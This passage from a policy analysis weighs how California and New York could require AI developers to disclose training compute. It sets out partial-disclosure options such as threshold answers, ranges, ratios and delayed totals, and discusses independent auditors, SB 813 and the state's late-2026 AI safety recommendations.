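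Developers may also count training compute differently. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a developer that left out the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning would report a quarter less for that stage than one that included it. Whether developers count the compute used to generate synthetic data with an older model could make a larger difference. Differences between published totals might then reflect counting methods as much as the models themselves. The state could reduce the problem by requiring developers to say what they had counted. Even without that requirement, a 25% error would matter only for a model very close to the threshold, and it would hardly affect a trend of fivefold growth a year.

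The last objection is that the compute figure would do little for safety. Nobody can tell from a total of 4×10^27 whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and the tests in a system card address that directly. Under Anthropic's proposal, public risk reports should let readers reach roughly the same conclusion about a model's risk as someone with access to all the developer's information. Anthropic evidently thinks this is possible without a compute figure, since its list of required contents doesn't include one. It has a commercial interest in that answer, but the reasoning is sound for a single model that a company has already tested thoroughly. It is weaker for a model that a company hasn't tested because it decided that the law didn't apply. The compute figure would show if that decision was wrong.

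### Partial disclosure

Much of the dispute is about publishing exact totals on the day of release, but the state could ask for less. The table shows what several options would reveal about a hypothetical model released in January 2027 and trained with 6×10^26 operations, up from 2×10^26 for its predecessor.

| What the developer would disclose | What readers would learn | What would stay secret |
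|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, for each model | More than 10^26 operations | Whether it took slightly more or a hundred times more |
| A tenfold range | Between 10^26 and 10^27 | That compute had tripled since the last model |
| A narrower range | Between 3×10^26 and 10^27, one range above its predecessor | The exact growth |
| The ratio to the last model | Three times as much compute | Both totals |
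| The exact total after two years | 6×10^26, in January 2029 | Everything about scale until then |
| The exact total, to the state only | Nothing directly | Everything, unless the state published a summary |

Yes-or-no statements on whether a model passed the threshold would show which models a company regards as covered, and the Legislature could require them by adding a line to the transparency report. They would be most useful if developers also had to answer "no" for smaller models, because each "no" would give outsiders an upper limit to compare with their own estimates. They would reveal little about the largest models, whose training compute is far above 10^26.

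Ranges would help more with Epoch AI's least certain estimates, because a tenfold range is about a hundredth as wide as the range Epoch AI gives for them. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a company's largest model would move into a new tenfold range about every 17 months, or a new threefold range about every eight. Developers would have a reason to resist narrow ranges, since a rival could learn almost as much from them as from the exact total.

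A ratio shows how much training compute has grown without revealing the totals, but it protects the developer only while all the totals stay secret. If one leaked, anyone could calculate the others from the ratios.

Delaying publication of exact training compute totals is the best answer to the trade-secret objection. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a two-year-old total describes a model trained with a twenty-fifth of the compute used for the newest one, and competitors will probably have found the methods behind it by other means. Researchers could still use the total to measure progress, but nobody could check whether the law covered a model until long after its release. If developers stated on release day whether the law covered a model, then published the exact total a year or two later, supporters of disclosure would get most of what they want without exposing a developer's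 latest methods.

The department's review covers only the definitions, so the Legislature would have to pass any requirement to publish this information. New York's office might be able to act sooner because it can write new disclosure rules.

California may also make its threshold easier to verify without making compute counts public. An auditor who had inspected the developer's records would count as a party other than the developer. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent organizations to assess AI models. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, gave the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria. It also asked for recommendations on placing these organizations inside large developers' labs and having them verify the developers' transparency reports. An organization with that access could check a compute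 count against the developer's records and report only whether the model was above or below 10^26.

The state released its recommendations on 18 November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for independent testing and verification during training, before release and after release, and for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. The compute threshold would matter less if baseline standards applied to every company, though the state would still need a way to decide which companies faced the most expensive duties. The September order didn't list the definition of a frontier model among the subjects to examine, and the recommendations in the announcement don't mention it either.

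Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the department files its report on time, lawmakers will have its advice on the threshold before they start work on that legislation. They will also have the Carnegie Endowment's advice on implementing SB 53, published in *Trust but Verify* (2026). *Trust but Verify* lists the choice of companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.
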